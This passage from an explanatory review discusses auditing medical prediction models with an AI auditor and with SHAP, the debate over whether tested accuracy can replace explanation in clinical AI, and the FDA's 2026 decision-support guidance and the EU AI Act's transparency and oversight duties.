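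GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the model, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. The test mostly required a minimum effect on the model's average behaviour. Most of the failures were small steps in risk that were in the model but fell below that minimum. Others applied only to some patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of the checkable reports, described problems that the program could not find in the model.

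The planted flaw was at the top of the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. A hospital can't rely on the first item alone, though, because it doesn't know whether its model has a serious flaw. On the eight models without planted flaws, 21 of 24 runs still listed at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the test in six of those runs, and in 11 the program couldn't find it in the model. Liu and Yang therefore suggest that a program check every report before a person reads it. A program can do this because the reports concern only the model's predictions.

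### Faithful descriptions and medical truth

In each run, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula meant to reproduce the audited model's predictions. On average, these formulas captured 97.6% of the variation in the model's output (R² = 0.976), compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula that an analyst fitted. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas typically had 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance, while the analyst's had 42.

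It also listed relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect, such as two findings that together raised the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and Yang tested 601 of these, all from the models without planted flaws, on patients who joined the trial later. For comparison, they tested random pairs of findings and the strongest candidates from a regression scan, a conventional statistical search of the training data. The last column of the table covers only relationships that had first passed the same test on the training data.

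| Source | Tested | Held in later patients | Held after passing the training check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The scan's 28% can't be fairly compared with GPT-6 Astra's 11%, because the scan's list was shorter and included only its strongest candidates. After the training check, the two did about equally well. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's surviving relationships were also on the scan's list, so reading the models added little to what the data already showed.

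A model learns some patterns that exist only by chance in its training patients. Suppose that, among those patients, people who took aspirin and woke up with their symptoms happened to die more often. A flexible model might learn this, and a faithful description of the model would show it as accurately as the effect of age, although the pattern doesn't hold for stroke patients in general. A pattern that does hold in later patients can still be a bad basis for treatment, as the asthma rule would have been.

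Liu and Yang also tested whether seeing the weights helped. On two neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's formulas had an average R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. This agrees with the view in *The medical algorithmic audit* that submitting cases gives auditors most of what they need. But the comparison included only six runs with the weights, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of up to 32 units each. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the result doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find faults. It is also weak evidence about models with billions of weights, which researchers study with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

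### Notes that give away the answer

A model can also score well because its data contain information that it shouldn't have when it makes the prediction. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) looked for this in a model that reads hospital notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 operations, 438 of them followed by discharge the next day. The researchers had already filtered the notes by date, but a note from the day of surgery might still say "likely home tomorrow". A model that relies on this phrase bases its prediction on the surgeon's plan rather than on evidence that the patient is ready to leave.

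The audit used SHAP to measure how much each word raised the predicted chance of discharge. When a word had a large effect and was on a prepared list of suspicious terms, such as "discharge", "dc" and "tomorrow", the researchers masked it in the training notes. They then retrained the model and tested both versions on unaltered notes.

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
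| Sensitivity | 68% | 57% |
| Share of predicted discharges that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for discharge, 0 for a longer stay), so lower is better. The score improved even though the model became slightly worse at ranking patients, which suggests better calibration. The model also missed more of the patients who went home. Cho and colleagues accept this because the earlier performance came partly from phrases that revealed the plan.

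The results don't show that masking those particular words caused the change, because the researchers did not mask random words for comparison. Some of the masked phrases may also have been legitimate evidence, since a surgeon's expectation reflects how the patient is doing. The audit also relied on a prepared list, so it could remove only giveaways that someone had already thought of.

The way the researchers selected notes may have revealed which patients stayed longer. For patients who went home the next day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they describe removing notes from the day before discharge onwards. If that left in notes from days after the surgery, a model could recognise the longer stays from any mention of a second day in hospital, even with "tomorrow" masked.

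The hospital might not need the notes. Models that used only coded data, such as the type of operation and the patient's age, had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95 and lower Brier scores than either version of the text model.

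## Whether tested accuracy can replace explanation, and what regulators ask

An audit can show how often a model is right without showing why it gives a particular answer. Some philosophers and doctors think knowing a model's accuracy is enough to justify relying on it. Others also want an explanation, and still others want developers to build models whose workings people can read directly. Regulators in the United States and Europe face the same choice when they decide what the maker of a diagnostic program must tell the clinicians who use it.

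### The case for relying on tests

The philosopher Alex John London defends relying on tested accuracy by comparing AI models with drugs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood.

1. Medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or mistaken, so a convincing account of why something should work is weak evidence that it does.
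2. Careful tests can show that something works even when nobody knows why.

London concludes that proof of a model's accuracy can matter more than the ability to explain its answers.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that people have good reason to believe something if the belief comes from a process that usually produces true ones. Signs of a reliable model include good results in tests, results that hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. People can check these without seeing inside the model. But Durán and Jongsma add that a good reason to believe a result is not enough to justify acting on it. The doctor of the woman with the pacemaker could accept that heart failure is 72% likely and still prescribe antibiotics,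 because untreated pneumonia would be so dangerous.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, make a model transparent or reduce bias. They recommend thorough validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and caution against making explanations a requirement. A much better explanation method could overturn their conclusion, but it wouldn't undermine London's argument, which doesn't depend on explanations being poor.

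Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post hoc explanations can also do harm, by giving people a false sense of understanding. A doctor who follows LIME's weighted sum, for example, understands the approximation but may believe that they understand the model, and so see less reason to check its answer than a doctor who knows they don't understand it.

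The main weakness of the case for testing is that a test can reveal only what it measures. Accuracy tests on familiar data would have missed both the asthma rule and the COVID-19 shortcuts. London could fairly reply that these models needed better tests, including trials that measure patient outcomes, but a trial of the asthma rule might have exposed the danger only by sending asthma patients home. Doctors discovered it beforehand by reading the model. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of AI, and that explanation is the main tool against this. The asthma case supports that claim for people who audit a model, but it doesn't show that explanations help a doctor treating a single patient.

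An accurate model may also fail to help its users. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a program, trained on emergency calls in Copenhagen, that analysed calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests without giving reasons. In a randomised trial, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so sooner. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than dispatchers without alerts.

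Hildt reports that Amann and colleagues suggested explanations might have made the dispatchers more willing to act on the alerts. But nobody studied why dispatchers didn't act on them, and the program's many false alarms may partly explain it. An explanation that only made dispatchers more compliant would also have made them send more ambulances to people who didn't need one. The trial is better evidence for testing the model and its users together, which is how researchers discovered the problem.

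### Reasons for patients and for responsible doctors

Amann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that leaving explanations out of decision support threatens core values of medical ethics. One such argument is that doctors have a duty to justify a treatment and patients have a right to question it, and when a model has influenced the treatment, neither can do this properly without knowing why the model gave its advice.

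That second premise is doubtful. The woman's doctor could justify diuretics by pointing to the ultrasound, without mentioning the model's reasons. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain, but they are responsible for knowing how accurate a test is, when it tends to fail, and whether the result fits the patient. By the same standard, a doctor would be responsible for relying on a model sensibly, even if nobody could say how it reached its answer.

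Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, take patients' interests as their starting point and find that current explanation methods serve them poorly. A patient might reasonably ask:

- What other diagnoses did you consider?
- Why did you follow the AI's advice?
- How good is the AI, and has anyone tested it on people like me?
- Who developed it, and do they have a conflict of interest?

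A heatmap doesn't contain the answers to any of these questions. Ploug and Holm trace such questions to three kinds of concern. Some patients want to know how certain the diagnosis is before they make a serious decision. Others are surprised by the diagnosis and want to know why they don't have the disease they expected. Still others suspect that something went wrong, perhaps because a company influenced the system or because staff lacked training.

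Patients surprised by a diagnosis need a contrastive explanation, such as why they have heart failure rather than pneumonia. According to Ploug and Holm, doctors naturally reason this way because they look for the disease that best explains the findings, while most AI systems don't explicitly compare the possibilities. SHAP and LIME can both explain a single patient's prediction, so Ploug and Holm overstate the problem when they describe current methods as explaining a model only in general. But a list of findings that raised the score for heart failure doesn't show what counted against pneumonia.

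Patients who doubt a diagnosis may need a way to contest it. Ploug and Holm think they will sometimes need a right to a second opinion, and that an explanation of the model will rarely affect their grounds for objecting. If the woman believes her doctor has missed an infection, a sputum culture or another doctor's examination would address her objection more directly than a SHAP chart. Patients therefore have a strong claim to reasons, but most of the reasons they need concern the evidence, the alternatives and the doctor's judgement.

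### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that a simplified explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. She also argues that a readable model can often be just as accurate, and calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth. Many models will usually fit limited data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable.

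Results on tabular patient data support her. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* cites a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as the scoring systems doctors already use. Lisboa (2023), in *Open your black box classifier*, makes the stronger claim that a readable model can represent any black box that predicts probabilities from tabular data, with no loss of performance. Even if that is true, such a model may not help a doctor much. For example, GPT-6 Astra's formulas for the stroke models were nearly exact but too long to take in.

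Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, say instead that more accurate medical models are often harder to interpret. Rudin denies only that they have to be, and whether they are probably depends on the data. Doctors can make sense of a single blood test result but not a single pixel. Even the chest X-ray network that scored each square separately could not be interpreted in any finer detail than a square.

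Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares explanations, tested reliability and readable models, and considers readable models the most promising. But he thinks opacity matters only if it makes it harder to build a model that works on new patients or for clinicians to make good decisions with it. This gives two objections to treating readability as a goal in itself. A readable model can still rely on a pattern that fails at the next hospital, and it may not help clinicians make better decisions, especially if it has hundreds of features, like the Michigan team's logistic regression.

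A readable model could be worth some loss of accuracy if people made better use of it. In an invented example, dispatchers recognise 75 of 100 cardiac arrests. A black box detects 15 of the 25 they miss, but they act on only a third of those alerts, which adds five cases. A readable model detects only 12, but they act on half, which adds six. The argument holds only if dispatchers respond more often to the readable model, and the experiments on explanations do not show that they would do so only when it was right.

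### Unusual patients and doctors who can't explain themselves

The dispute is partly about how far an average error rate applies to an individual patient. The hip fracture system's low overall error rate would have misled a doctor treating a patient with Paget's disease. Defenders of testing can ask for results by subgroup, but the groups soon become too small for a precise estimate. If a model makes one mistake among 20 test patients who resemble a particular patient, its error rate for such patients could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 25%.

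Defenders of explanation can argue that doctors need reasons most when the model's accuracy statistics don't apply to a patient. If an explanation shows that the model relied on a patient's pacemaker, the doctor might be alerted to a problem that no subgroup result covers. This would be an advantage, but only if the explanation is faithful to the model and the doctor notices the problem, and neither is safe to assume. Readable models avoid the first difficulty but not the second. When there is little evidence of how well the model works for an unusual patient, the safest response is usually to gather more evidence about the patient.

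The three positions also differ over whether people demand more from models than from doctors. A radiologist may recognise a fracture at a glance and be unable to say exactly how. Doctors can also give sincere reasons that did not determine their decision. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) criticises holding algorithms to a stricter standard. *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) argues that a stricter standard is right in some situations.

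There is at least one good reason to treat a radiologist and a model differently. A colleague can question the radiologist, who can look again, obtain new information and take responsibility for the result. A model's written rationale may sound like the same kind of answer but may leave out whatever changed the diagnosis. A faulty model can also make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, but that risk is a reason to test models more thoroughly than individual doctors, not to require a heatmap with every diagnosis. The comparison with a radiologist supports London's argument only if someone has measured the model's accuracy as carefully as London requires.

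### The US exemption for software that clinicians can review

US law uses the ability to review a recommendation to help decide which software needs federal oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. According to the FDA (2026), software must meet all four of these conditions:

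1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

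The first condition depends on the kind of data a program uses, and the Michigan model fails it because it analyses an X-ray. Even a perfect heatmap would not exempt the model, because a program that fails any one condition is a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that highlights abnormalities in an image and software that turns an image into a list of possible diagnoses. A program that works from the radiologist's written findings instead can qualify for the exemption.

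A version of the Michigan model without the X-ray would have a better chance of avoiding FDA oversight. The agency does not intend to focus on software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review, even if it gives only one diagnosis because the others are highly improbable. But such a program could fail the fourth condition if the decision is urgent.

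The FDA says that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the guidance for not saying exactly when a decision becomes time-critical. One example gives a rough indication, since software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk may escape oversight, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. A program meant for patients who suddenly need high-flow oxygen, like the woman with the pacemaker, could easily count as time-critical.

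The FDA's reason for this rule is automation bias, which the agency expects urgency to worsen. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper for this concern. The newer evidence is mixed. In the pathology study, time pressure increased reliance on the AI but not the number of harmful switches.

It is also unclear how much protection the opportunity to review provides, since heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased model in the respiratory failure trial. To qualify for the exemption, software must be intended to enable a review, but the guidance does not require proof that clinicians carry one out or catch errors. It says only that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information.

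### What the "basis" of a recommendation includes

The basis could mean the model's own reasons for its output or the clinical evidence behind the recommendation. The FDA's list of recommended information includes some of both, but most of it concerns evidence:

- the program's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, why that information is relevant and how good its quality must be
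- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the program, including its general method, the patients in its data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data

The FDA also says clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the program applied its logic to the patient. Developers may meet the condition in other ways, because the guidance is not legally binding.

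When a program applies a published guideline, its reasons for a recommendation are largely the same as the medical reasons for it. One program that recommends treatments for end-stage kidney disease identifies the guideline, shows how the patient meets its criteria and reports any missing information. A doctor can compare the patient with the guideline to see both why the program made the recommendation and whether it is a good one.

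The meanings differ when a program has learned its own rules from patient records. In another example, a program uses the written mammogram report and the patient's record to recommend follow-up. It does not qualify, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The evidence is lacking because the developer has not adequately disclosed the inputs or given enough detail about the data for a clinician to judge whether the results would apply elsewhere. The model's reasons are also missing, since the program doesn't identify the key variables that influenced its recommendation.

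"Basis" is best read as including both the evidence and the program's reasoning, with more emphasis on the evidence. That emphasis makes sense for a clinical check, because a doctor can compare the inputs and studies with the patient. The list of key variables is more useful for reviewing the program's reasoning, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows the variables the program actually relied on. The guidance sets no test of faithfulness, so a plausible but inaccurate list could make a program look easier to review than it is.

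Software that fails the conditions is still legal, but it counts as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. US law therefore treats a clinician's ability to review a recommendation partly as a substitute for federal oversight. This doesn't settle whether tested accuracy can replace explanation, because the FDA also expects validation results from exempt software, and the guidance doesn't specify what explanations a device must provide.

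### Transparency and human oversight in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on makers of high-risk AI systems, which Ploug and Holm say would include most or all AI in health care. Article 13, as adopted, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and known circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output.

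Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation of each diagnosis. A doctor could interpret the woman's 72% using calibration results from similar patients, without a heatmap. Someone who thinks a doctor must know the model's reasons to interpret its output would read the article more strictly. The words "where applicable" allow both readings. Either way, the article is about what the hospital can understand, so it does not by itself give patients the answers that Ploug and Holm think they need.

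Article 14, on human oversight, requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in the GPT-4o trial had training in AI and still did worse when given wrong recommendations. Being able to override the system also protects a patient only if someone realises that the system is wrong.

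These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. AI systems that are high-risk because of uses listed in Annex III of the Act must comply from 2 December 2027. Those that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by the laws in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Annex I includes the EU's regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, so the 2028 date applies to a high-risk diagnostic model regulated as a device. The law firm CMS also gives that date for AI in medical devices.

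The duties could narrow before then. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on transparency and oversight, because product laws already provide at least equal protection. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a private hospital could buy another copy of an older diagnostic model in 2029, and Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to it, though the medical device rules would.
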